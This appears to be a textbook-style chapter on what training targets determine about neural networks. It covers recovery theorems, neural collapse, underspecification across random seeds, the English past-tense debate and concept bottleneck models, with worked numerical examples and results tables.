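Suppose both networks have two hidden units and three classes, and for a certain input both output the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the first network, the class weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the first hidden activity must be ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, and the second must be ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. In the second network, the class weights are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its second activity is also 0.41, but its two activities must add up to 0.92, so the first is 0.51. If the two networks output the same probabilities for every input, the second network's first activity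 always equals the first network's first activity minus its second. One representation is therefore a linear map of the other, however complicated the two encoders are.

The argument works only if the number of classes, K, is at least M + 1, where M is the number of hidden units. The layer has M unknown activities, and K classes provide at most K − 1 independent equations. The class weights must also be varied enough to give M independent equations. A classifier with 512 hidden units and ten classes has at most nine. The condition is easier to meet in language models, where each possible next word or word fragment is a class. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 768 units in its last hidden layer and a vocabulary of 50,257.

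If the condition holds, every direction of the hidden layer affects the head's output, so network B is impossible. Roeder and colleagues have in effect restricted the fiber, so the predictor determines some properties of the representation. If a linear probe can decode a feature from one of two networks with the same predictor, a linear probe can also decode it from the other. The predictor still does not determine which features individual units respond to, because the two hidden layers can differ by a linear map that mixes units.

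Two separately trained networks never output exactly the same probabilities. Roeder and colleagues report that the networks' representations came closer to being linear maps of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. But their theorem compares networks only with each other, so two networks could have linearly related representations and still both fail to represent the variables that produced the data.

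### From agreement to recovery

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, supply the missing link by making assumptions about where the inputs and labels come from. Each example has a list of hidden variables z, such as the position, size and colour of an object. The list is a point on a sphere, and each class has a direction v on the same sphere. The points of a class cluster around its direction, with a density proportional to

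exp(κ v · z)

A larger κ means a tighter cluster. A fixed function then turns z into an image, always giving different images for different values of z. There must also be enough class directions, spread widely enough, to cover all the dimensions of z.

If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each class at a point z:

ln(probability of a / probability of b) = κ(vₐ − v_b) · z

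A network that minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log probability it gives to the correct labels, has to match the true label probabilities. The log ratios of the network's probabilities are weighted sums of its hidden activities, and the true log ratios are weighted sums of z. With enough classes, the hidden activities must therefore be a linear map of z. Up to this linear map, the encoder has undone the function that produced the image, although no label specified a position or a size.

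Each label only names a class, but labels carry information about a point's position because the clusters overlap. A point halfway between two classes gets each label about half the time, and a point nearer to one class gets that class's label more often. Over many examples, these frequencies show how far a point lies in each direction.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 simulated examples. They measured how much of the variation in the true variables a linear map could recover from the trained network's representation.

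| True variables | Classes | κ | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

The theorem allows any positive κ, but recovery was much worse when κ was large and the clusters were tight. The formula suggests why. If two classes have directions 60° apart, the odds that a point at the centre of one belongs to that class rather than the other are about 148 to 1 when κ is 10, and about 70 billion to 1 when κ is 50. A thousand labels are too few to distinguish odds of a billion to one from odds of 70 billion to one, so they contain little information about where a point lies within its cluster.

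The researchers also trained classifiers on images from computer-generated scenes and robot set-ups, where the true variables are known. In one data set, they trained a classifier on object shape and could then decode object size from its hidden layer with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. For one viewing angle in the same data set, the correlation was 0.93 from the hidden layer and 0.04 from the pixels.

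The theorem cannot fully explain such results. Another of these data sets, dSprites, has only three shapes, and three classes provide only two independent log ratios. Yet a linear decoder could read scale, horizontal position and vertical position from the representation, each with a correlation of at least 0.92. The positions could already be read from the pixels with a correlation of 0.92, so some of this information had probably carried over from the input. This is possible because the outputs don't limit how much information a hidden layer retains.

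### The part that the head cannot see

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved a version of the theorem that separates what the labels determine from what they leave open. They assume that:

- a continuous and invertible function turns n variables z into the input;
- the true class probabilities are the softmax of Wz, where W is a fixed table of weights;
- the encoder can be any continuous function into m hidden units, followed by a linear head with weights U;
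- training finds the lowest possible cross-entropy, averaged over all the inputs that could occur and not just over a training set.

The class probabilities may depend on only some of the variables, or on a few combinations of them. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations that matter (the rank of W). If the hidden layer has at least n′ units, then every optimal network satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z),  with UA = W and Uν(z) = 0

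The first term, Az, is a linear map of the variables and contains every combination of them that affects the labels. The leftover term, ν(z), lies in directions that don't affect the head's output. It can be zero, nonlinear, or anything else, because it has no effect on the loss.

In the bird example, suppose s is now a number that measures how much a bird looks like a waterbird, and b is the brightness of the background. If the probability of the label "waterbird" depends only on s, then n is 2 and n′ is 1. With two hidden units and head weights of (1, 0), the representations (s, 0), (s, b) and (s, b³) are all optimal, and they are in the same fiber because they have the same predictor. The labels determine that a linear probe can find s, but not whether or how the hidden layer represents b.

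This is why the recovery theorems are compatible with the fiber criterion. The assumptions about the data and the head restrict the possible pairs enough that one property, the linear readability of whatever the labels depend on, is the same throughout the fiber. The leftover term still contains the appended variable. That term vanishes only when the head ignores no direction, as in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues.

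If the hidden layer has fewer than n′ units, recovery usually fails altogether because the encoder cannot pass on all the combinations that matter. The best available encoding is then generally a nonlinear distortion of them. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight relevant combinations and 64 classes. With fewer than eight hidden units, nonlinear encoders matched the true class probabilities better than linear ones. With eight or more, both matched them almost perfectly. The targets in this experiment were the exact class probabilities, which are far more informative than the single label that an example usually has.

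The theorem shows only that mixtures of the variables can be recovered, but further assumptions can make it possible to separate them. One is sparsity, which means that only a few variables are non-zero in any one example. Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 variables and made the class probabilities depend on only eight combinations of them. An ordinary linear decoder could recover about half of the variation in the 16 variables from the eight hidden activities. A decoder that looked for solutions with few non-zero variables recovered nearly all of it. When Zhou and Klindt had to estimate the variables without any of their true values, the average correlation between the estimates and the true values was about 0.86 with one non-zero variable per example, and lower with more.

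Each hidden unit encodes exactly one variable under a different set of assumptions. These are that the variables and activities are never negative, that there are exactly as many hidden units as variables, and that training picks the optimal solution with the least total activity (with the overall scale held fixed). In simulations with five variables, only three of ten runs came close to this arrangement within a million updates, but with enough weight decay all ten did. Giving each variable a random sign almost eliminated the match between units and variables. The data and a general penalty on the weights can therefore affect whether single units have a recognisable meaning, even when the predictor is the same.

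### When each class shrinks to a point

Experiments on image classifiers seem to contradict the recovery theorems from another side. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued to train networks after they had classified every training image correctly. The last hidden layer gradually became simpler, and the researchers called this neural collapse. It has four properties, which Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, restate as follows:

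1. The representations of all training examples in a class converge to their average.
2. After one subtracts the overall average, these class averages have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as wide as possible.
3. The head's weights for each class line up with the average of that class.
4. The head chooses the class whose average is nearest to the representation.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let the K centred averages have length 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. This squared length consists of K ones and K(K − 1) terms equal to c, so

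K + K(K − 1)c = 0,  which gives  c = −1/(K − 1)

For two classes the averages point in opposite directions. For three they are 120° apart, and for ten about 96°.

In a completely collapsed layer, a training image's representation encodes only its class. All pictures of dogs would have the same activities, so no probe could distinguish a poodle from a terrier, or a dog on grass from a dog on a sofa. The representation of a dog would also be exactly as far from that of a cat as from that of a truck, because ordinary class labels don't encode similarities between classes. The network that learned about canaries, salmon and oaks kept such similarities because its targets included properties that several items shared.

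Theorists usually explain neural collapse with the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the encoder and treats each training example's last hidden activities as numbers that can be adjusted freely, with a penalty on the squares of the activities and weights. Suppose that two examples of the same class have activities of 1 and 3 in a certain unit. Their squares add up to 10, but would add up to only 8 if both activities were 2. Averaging the two examples' activities in every unit also averages their outputs, which cannot raise the total squared error because both examples have the same target. The optimal solution therefore gives every example in a class the same activities. Without the penalty, the activities could still differ in directions that the head ignores, because those differences would not affect the output.

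Massion and colleagues used this model with a squared loss to find out which properties depend on how people encode the labels as numbers. The usual code for the second of three classes is (0, 1, 0), but any set of three different vectors would do. They prove that the representations within a class collapse whatever the code. The alignment between the head's weights and the class averages does depend on the code. Rotating all the target vectors rotates the optimal head but leaves the hidden representations the same, so the weights and averages no longer line up. With balanced classes, they still match after a rotation or reflection.

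The arrangement of the class averages also depends on the bias in the head. With the usual code and no bias, the uncentred averages are at right angles to one another. With an unpenalised bias, they have the wide angles of neural collapse even before centring. Exactly which codes lead to these angles is still an open question.

Real networks approach collapse without completing it, and the small differences that remain can be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on only the five merged labels until it converged. They then clustered the hidden representations without using any labels. The clusters reconstructed the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on the test images, close to the accuracy of the same architecture trained on all ten labels.

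The merged labels did not contain the distinction between the two classes in a pair, so it must have come from the images and the way the network processes them, both of which the unconstrained features model leaves out. The result also shows that measuring near-total collapse is not evidence that the finer information has gone, because a difference can be tiny compared with the distance between classes and still be consistent enough to sort the images.

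### Uncertain labels and memorised labels

Full collapse would destroy the information that is preserved according to the recovery theorems. The results on collapse and recovery can both be correct because they concern the minima of different losses.

Of all the people who might label two blurred photographs of birds, 80% would call the first bird a waterbird and 60% would say the same of the second. Over many labels, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs log odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for the first photograph and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for the second. The hidden layer has to represent the two photographs differently for the network to produce these different outputs. The recovery theorems apply to this situation because they average the loss over every example that could occur.

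Now suppose that each photograph appears in the training set with a single label, and that both labels happen to be "waterbird". The loss on each photograph keeps falling as the predicted probability of "waterbird" approaches 1, however large the log odds already are. The best output is therefore the same for both photographs, and the labels no longer distinguish them. A network that can fit every training label does not need to represent the two differently, and a penalty on activities or weights can then favour a single hidden representation for the whole class.

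The assumptions of the recovery theorems exclude this case. A softmax of Wz with finite weights never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the true labels are always somewhat uncertain. The simulations with tight clusters are an intermediate case, because their labels were uncertain in principle but hardly ever in a sample of 1,000.

Neural collapse better describes classifiers that see the same clearly labelled images hundreds of times. Language models are closer to the conditions of the recovery theorems in two respects, because many different words can follow the same text and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden layer. But the theorems also require that the text comes from a list of variables, and that the log probabilities of the next word are weighted sums of those variables. Nobody has shown that this is true of ordinary text.

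### One picture from two networks

Networks with the same outputs can differ in the parts that produce those outputs, not only in contrived, unused extras like the variable appended to network B. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the activity of each hidden unit across all positions can also be viewed as a picture.

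Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors picked the images they liked, and the site randomly changed the underlying networks to produce the next generation. After many generations, this produced recognisable pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks with the same layers and units to draw the same pictures.

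Although the two networks produced nearly identical outputs, their hidden units differed. In the bred skull network, many units showed symmetrical patterns or whole parts of the face. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and changing a weight usually distorted several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's version a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what could be one feature, such as left-right symmetry, and entangled because the same units affect unrelated features.

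They argue that large networks trained by gradient descent may have the same defect, and that it could limit their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. This is a hypothesis for large networks, and there are reasons to doubt that the skull example applies to them.

The bred network's skull descended from a long series of simpler images, each selected by a person, whereas the network trained by gradient descent was given only the finished picture. Part of the difference between the networks may therefore come from this history rather than from how their weights were changed. People may also have preferred images whose offspring varied in interesting ways, which would favour networks with separately adjustable parts.

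Training on a single picture also does little to encourage shared features. If a network computes the left and right halves of one skull separately, there are no other examples on which this would cause errors. If it had to draw many different skulls from many angles, computing each half separately would take more of the network's capacity. The family-tree network developed shared features when it had to learn a hundred facts with six hidden units, and the modular-addition networks developed waves when weight decay penalised memorising.

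Looking at units and weights one by one may also exaggerate the disorder. In the recovery theorems, each unit in a hidden layer can respond to a mixture of variables, making the layer look entangled, even though a linear map could recover every variable from the layer as a whole. Such mixing would not account for a feature computed separately in different parts of the network, because a linear map of one layer cannot turn two computations into one. The finished picture of the skull therefore did not determine whether the network treated the skull's two halves as one symmetrical object.

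## Correction compared with explicit specification

The networks that drew the skull had a target for every pixel, so the targets determined every output but not how the network computed it. Most training sets cover a tiny fraction of the inputs a network will later receive, so they also leave its outputs on the rest undetermined. A written rule, by contrast, also applies to cases its author never saw.

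In supervised correction, a training procedure changes a system's weights according to the difference between its outputs and known outcomes. In explicit specification, a person writes the rule or the internal variables that the system should use. Suppose a teacher wants a machine that picks out round objects. She has a box of objects in which all the round ones, and only the round ones, are red, but she has not noticed this.

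If she chooses specification, she can use a standard measure of roundness, 4π × area ÷ perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and lower for any other outline. Her program might accept every outline that scores at least 0.9. It would reject a square, which scores 0.79, but accept an octagonal stop sign, which scores 0.95. The rule is not quite what she meant, but she can work that out by hand before she runs the program. She can also see that the rule doesn't use colour, so the program will accept a blue ball.

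If she chooses correction, she trains a network with a target of 1 for each round object in the box and 0 for each of the others. She still has to specify a good deal:

- the architecture, including which properties of an object the network receives as input;
- the loss, which determines how much each kind of mistake counts;
- the examples and their targets;
- the starting weights, or the range from which the program draws them at random;
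- the optimiser, including the learning rate, any weight decay and the point at which training stops.

None of these choices is an explicit instruction to use the shape, but some can rule out an alternative. For instance, a network that receives only outlines cannot rely on colour. Convolutional networks have a similar constraint because their shared weights should make them respond to a shifted pattern as they do to the original, though in practice they do so only approximately. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites measurements in which trained transformers, which lack this constraint, came even closer than convolutional networks to treating shifted images alike.

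### The argument in four steps

The argument that correction differs fundamentally from specification runs as follows:

1. Targets constrain a network's outputs only on the examples given.
2. Many functions satisfy those constraints.
3. Training selects one of these functions by its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well.
4. So what the network learns depends on facts that nobody stated as requirements.

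In the teacher's case, the loss includes only objects from the box. Correcting the output for a red ball will usually also change the output for a blue ball, but the size of that change depends on the network, not on any target for blue balls.

Even if shape and colour are the only properties that matter, four functions fit everything in the box:

| Object | In the box? | "Round" | "Red" | "Round and red" | "Round or red" |
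|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ball | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cube | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single output unit with two weights can show how training selects among solutions. One input is 1 if the object is round and 0 if not, the other is 1 if it is red and 0 if not, and the unit has no bias. Both weights get the same correction on a red ball, where both inputs are 1, and neither changes on a blue cube, where both inputs are 0. Training therefore never changes the difference between the weights, and it ends when they add up to 1.

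If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, and the output for a blue ball is 0.5, which favours neither answer. If the weight for "round" starts at 0.3 and the weight for "red" at −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the output for a blue ball is 0.7. With the starting weights exchanged, it is 0.3. The scale of the inputs matters too. If both weights start at zero but a sensor reports red as 2 instead of 1, the weights for "round" and "red" end at 0.2 and 0.4. A blue ball then gets 0.2 and a red cube 0.8, so colour counts more than shape, although the teacher never asked for this. The loss on the box is zero in all of these cases.

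For linear models like this one, gradient descent starting from zero weights always finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. When several regularities fit the data, which one a deep network learns is more complicated and is a large subject of its own.

### Fitting random labels

Two yes-or-no features leave only four candidates. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much freedom a practical network has. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random class, then trained standard image classifiers on these labels without changing the training settings. Because the labels had no connection with the images, a network could fit them only by memorizing them. The results below are for training without weight decay or artificially altered copies of the images.

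| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

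Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Zhang's team also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, and the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

The best evidence for step 2, that many functions fit the same targets, comes from a variation in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training image, so they gave correct labels for the images with true labels and arbitrary labels for the rest. If we treat the randomly labelled images as a test set, these weights fit all the true training labels but fail the test. Such weights therefore exist in the same architectures that normally do well.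 Fitting the true labels does not rule them out, so something else must lead ordinary training to avoid them.

Removing both weight decay and altered copies of the training images lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so they are not the main reason it classifies new images well. With such restraints, the ImageNet network still fit about 90% of the random labels, but AlexNet with weight decay could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

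Later work has made these results less strange, though networks can still fit random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained this way still pick up properties of the images, which can help or hurt when they later train on another task. A hidden layer therefore learns something from the inputs even if the targets are meaningless. Wilson points out that Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method, can also fit noisy labels perfectly and still do reasonably well on new images. In his view, a learner can safely have a huge range of functions available as long as it has a "soft" preference among them. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line if the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise.

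Wilson supports this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples, and P(h) is the weight assigned to the learned function h before seeing the data. If P(h) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, roughly the weight for a network that fits in 10,000 bits, then 50,000 examples guarantee with 95% probability that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 0.26.

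Wilson takes such bounds as support for preferring simple functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to success on new examples. A function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another, so whether it counts as simple depends on the code. Wilson's bound is compatible with this objection because it holds for any weighting chosen in advance, including one that favours complicated functions. It therefore gives a good guarantee only when the learner's preferences happen to suit the task.

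The bound also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. For the teacher, that means more objects from the same box, where everything round is red. All four functions in her table would get a perfect score on those objects.

### Equally good predictors that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for this situation in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then tested the copies on damaged images and on ObjectNet,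 a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The copies shared one initial training run on a far bigger collection of images and differed only in their fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
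| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Two ResNets gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

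Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, a model trained on books and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned them to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about a profession as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The fine-tuning task did not determine how much a network would rely on gender, which depended partly on the random seed.

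Other failures occur because the targets conflict with what people want. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks contained a doctor's judgement, possibly based on information missing from the photograph, so the best predictor on the training data had to use them, and every training run should show the same defect. By contrast, the teacher's targets fit "round" perfectly but also fit other rules, so different runs can learn different things. Differences between seeds are therefore evidence of underspecification, but agreement is not evidence against it, because all 50 networks could have learned "red".

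### Three objections

One objection is that written specifications have gaps too, as the stop sign showed. It applies to the contrast people draw from step 4, not to the first three steps, and it is partly right. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models that write programs from incomplete task descriptions. On one set of short programming tasks, the models produced ten programs with indistinguishable behaviour for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete descriptions. In those cases, the programs all followed one reading of the description, and nothing in them showed that it allowed another. Someone who writes an instruction for such a model relies on its inductive bias to fill the gaps.

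An exact rule can also contain numbers that the data do not determine. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two constants, a transmission rate β and the number of days D that an infected person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair, and only about 4.5% with the second. Because the rule is written down, anyone can see which combination of constants the data do not determine and which further measurement would determine it, whereas a trained network has no such written rule to inspect.

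Another reply is that enough varied data will leave only one function that fits, which would undermine step 2. Two more objects would be enough for the teacher. A blue ball with a target of 1 rules out "red" and "round and red", and a red cube with a target of 0 rules out "round or red". But 20 yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 kinds of object, and if one kind is missing from the training set, at least two functions still fit. A learner that considers only single features needs far less data. It starts with 20 candidates, and if the features vary independently, each example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so ten examples will almost always be enough. So few examples are enough only because the learner has excluded nearly all the possible functions beforehand, and that exclusion is itself an inductive bias.

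In practice, more data reduces the differences between trained networks but does not eliminate them. Two BiT networks disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, half as many as two ResNets, yet BiT's accuracy on low-contrast images varied more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs at each of several model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Early in training, as the models began to use context, the runs' next-word predictions diverged even though every run's predictions were improving. Runs of the larger models later converged again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the runs ended further apart than they had started. These models are small by current standards, and the trend with size favours the objection, at least for common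 words, but runs can still converge on something no one intended.

The last objection is that a precise labelling procedure is itself a rule, so a teacher who labels objects by applying the word "round" has stated the requirement, contrary to step 4. She has, but the training procedure receives only her labels for the objects in the box. An exact written rule also produced every target for modular addition, yet without a restraint on their weights the networks only memorised the training sums. A labelling rule determines the predictor only if the examples cover every possible input, as the 64 patterns did for the mirror-symmetry network, and the network fits them all. Even then, as Sevetlidis showed, the rule does not determine the hidden layer. The rule is still useful because the teacher can use it to label a blue ball as soon as she thinks of one.

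### The English past tense

Linguists and network researchers have argued since the 1980s about one case of this choice, the English past tense. Most verbs follow a rule that is easy to write down: add *-ed*, pronounced as *t* in "sacked", as *d* in "sagged" and as an extra syllable in "patted". Others belong to small families, such as "cling" and "fling", or follow no pattern, as with "go" and "went".

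In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn verb stems into past tenses without writing any rules into it. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes the model and the dispute that followed. The network learned from 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular. It represented each word as overlapping groups of three sounds, described by phonetic features. A single layer of trained weights connected the features of the stem to those of the past tense. Like a perceptron, the network had hand-designed features and no trained hidden layer. Rumelhart and McClelland claimed that it went through the same stages as children, who are widely thought to say "came" at first, then "comed", and then "came" again.

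In a long 1988 criticism, Pinker and Prince estimated that the network ranked the correct form highest for only about 67% of verbs. It made mistakes that people rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged". It went through the childlike stages only because its training began with mostly irregular verbs and then added many regular ones, whereas the mixture children hear stays constant. Pinker and Prince proposed instead that people form regular past tenses by a rule and look up irregular ones in memory.

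Some of the network's failings came from what its designers had specified. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same groups of three sounds, so the network would have represented them identically, and no amount of correction could have trained it to treat them differently. Pinker and Prince nevertheless suggested that their theoretical objections would apply to any neural network.

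Researchers responded during the 1990s with networks that had hidden layers, but most still needed words of a fixed size or only sorted words into classes. Plunkett and Marchman, for example, used invented three-syllable words. Albright and Hayes instead built a program that compares stems with past tenses and writes its own explicit rules.

Kirov and Cotterell tested this rule-writing program against a more modern network that reads and produces words one sound at a time. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held back a tenth of all the verbs for the final test.

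| Verbs | Rule-writing program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, seen in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Regular, new | 100% | 98.9% |
| Irregular, seen in training | 0% | 97.6% |
| Irregular, new | 0% | 28.6% |
| All new verbs | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The overall difference on new verbs is not statistically significant, and there were few new irregular verbs. But the network had learned both patterns without any built-in knowledge of phonetics. It produced "slung" for the unseen verb "sling", evidently from verbs such as "cling". Its mistakes on new irregular verbs were all of the kind children make, such as "throwed". Kirov and Cotterell also compared both systems' output with the past tenses people gave for invented verbs such as "rife". The network's probabilities for regular forms correlated at 0.48 with people's choices, compared with 0.35 for the rule-writing program.

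These results answer Pinker and Prince's complaint about accuracy, but they don't show whether such a network contains a rule. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately leave that question aside. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines it using a different kind of word formation. Some English adjectives form nouns with *-ity* ("available", "availability") and others with *-ness* ("selfish", "selfishness"), and both endings are common for adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*. A rule and an analogy with known words predict the same answer where usage is fully regular, so only the variable cases can distinguish between them.

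The researchers gave 200 invented adjectives to GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They compared its choices with those of Albright and Hayes's rule program and of an analogy program, which stores every known word and copies the most similar ones. The two programs matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings. On *-ous*, the best version of the analogy program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time, and the best version of the rule program 66%. On *-ive*, the figures were 69% and 66%, which is not a significant difference.

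A second test supports analogy more strongly. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were frequent in its training text than about rare ones, for every ending, including the most regular. If it formed every noun from an *-ish* adjective by rule, its confidence in those nouns should not depend on their frequency. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules for any of these endings. The evidence shows that the model stores information about individual words, but it could also contain something more general. The researchers drew their conclusion from the model's outputs and did not intervene on its hidden layers to see which mechanism produced them.

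They also found that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J is also influenced by how often each word occurs. This difference bears directly on step 4. For the invented word "pepulative", GPT-J favours *-ness*, probably because its training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Kirov and Cotterell avoided this effect by giving every verb equal weight in training, as research on human learners suggests. In ordinary next-word training, each occurrence of a word is another target, so frequent words have more influence even though nobody specified this. GPT-4, a later and larger model, matched the preferences of 22 English speakers on *-ive* and *-ous* even less well than GPT-J did.

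### What correction gains and loses

Correction can capture regularities that people recognise but cannot put into words. Seen at an angle that makes its outline three times as wide as it is high, an ordinary plate scores only 0.66 on the teacher's formula and fails, although she would call it round without hesitation. She could add clauses about viewing angles, objects half hidden behind others, and so on, but she could never be sure the list was complete. With correction, she only has to label the photographs.

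In exchange, she gives up a written specification that she can check. She can find the mistake about stop signs by reading her formula, but Kirov and Cotterell had to run their network to discover that it would turn "thin" into "thun" and "drawl" into "drooled". D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which check a trained network against particular requirements. The teacher could show her network pairs of objects that differ only in colour and see whether its answer changes. To design that test, she first has to state that colour should not matter, which is part of the specification she had avoided writing.

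Tests can cover only the requirements somebody thinks of. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the fine-tuning. Two networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability differed clearly on images from a fifth. The researchers could see the difference because they had set aside images from that camera for testing.

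## Supervising the hidden layer directly

The teacher could also combine specification with correction. She could name the variables the network should use, such as outline and colour, and label every object in the box for each of them. Training would then correct both the final answer and specific hidden units towards her labels. She would not need a formula for roundness, and she could read the network's estimate of an object's outline from a known unit.

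### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which an encoder turns the input into one number for each named concept, and a head computes the final prediction from those numbers alone. One network graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another sorted photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final outcome.

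Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, while the head learns to predict the outcome from the true concept labels. Sequential training uses the same encoder, but the head learns from the encoder's predictions. Joint training changes both parts together to lower

total loss = loss on the final prediction + λ × (sum of the losses on the concepts)

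The number λ sets how much the concepts count. At zero this is ordinary training, and as λ grows it approaches sequential training.

In joint training, a concept unit receives error signals from both the final prediction and its own target, and the two can conflict. Suppose the losses are half the squared errors, with the concept loss weighted by λ. A unit outputs 0.7 for a concept with a target of 1, its outgoing weight is 2, and the final output is 0.5 too high. The final prediction contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the unit's error signal, and the concept loss contributes λ × (0.7 − 1) = −0.3λ. If λ is 1, the total is 0.7, so the correction lowers the unit's output, moving it away from its target. The output moves towards the target only if λ is above about 3.3.

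| Training | X-ray grade (root mean square error) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept targets | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. Concept targets also made the concepts much easier to read than in an ordinary network, where a probe made about three times as many errors.

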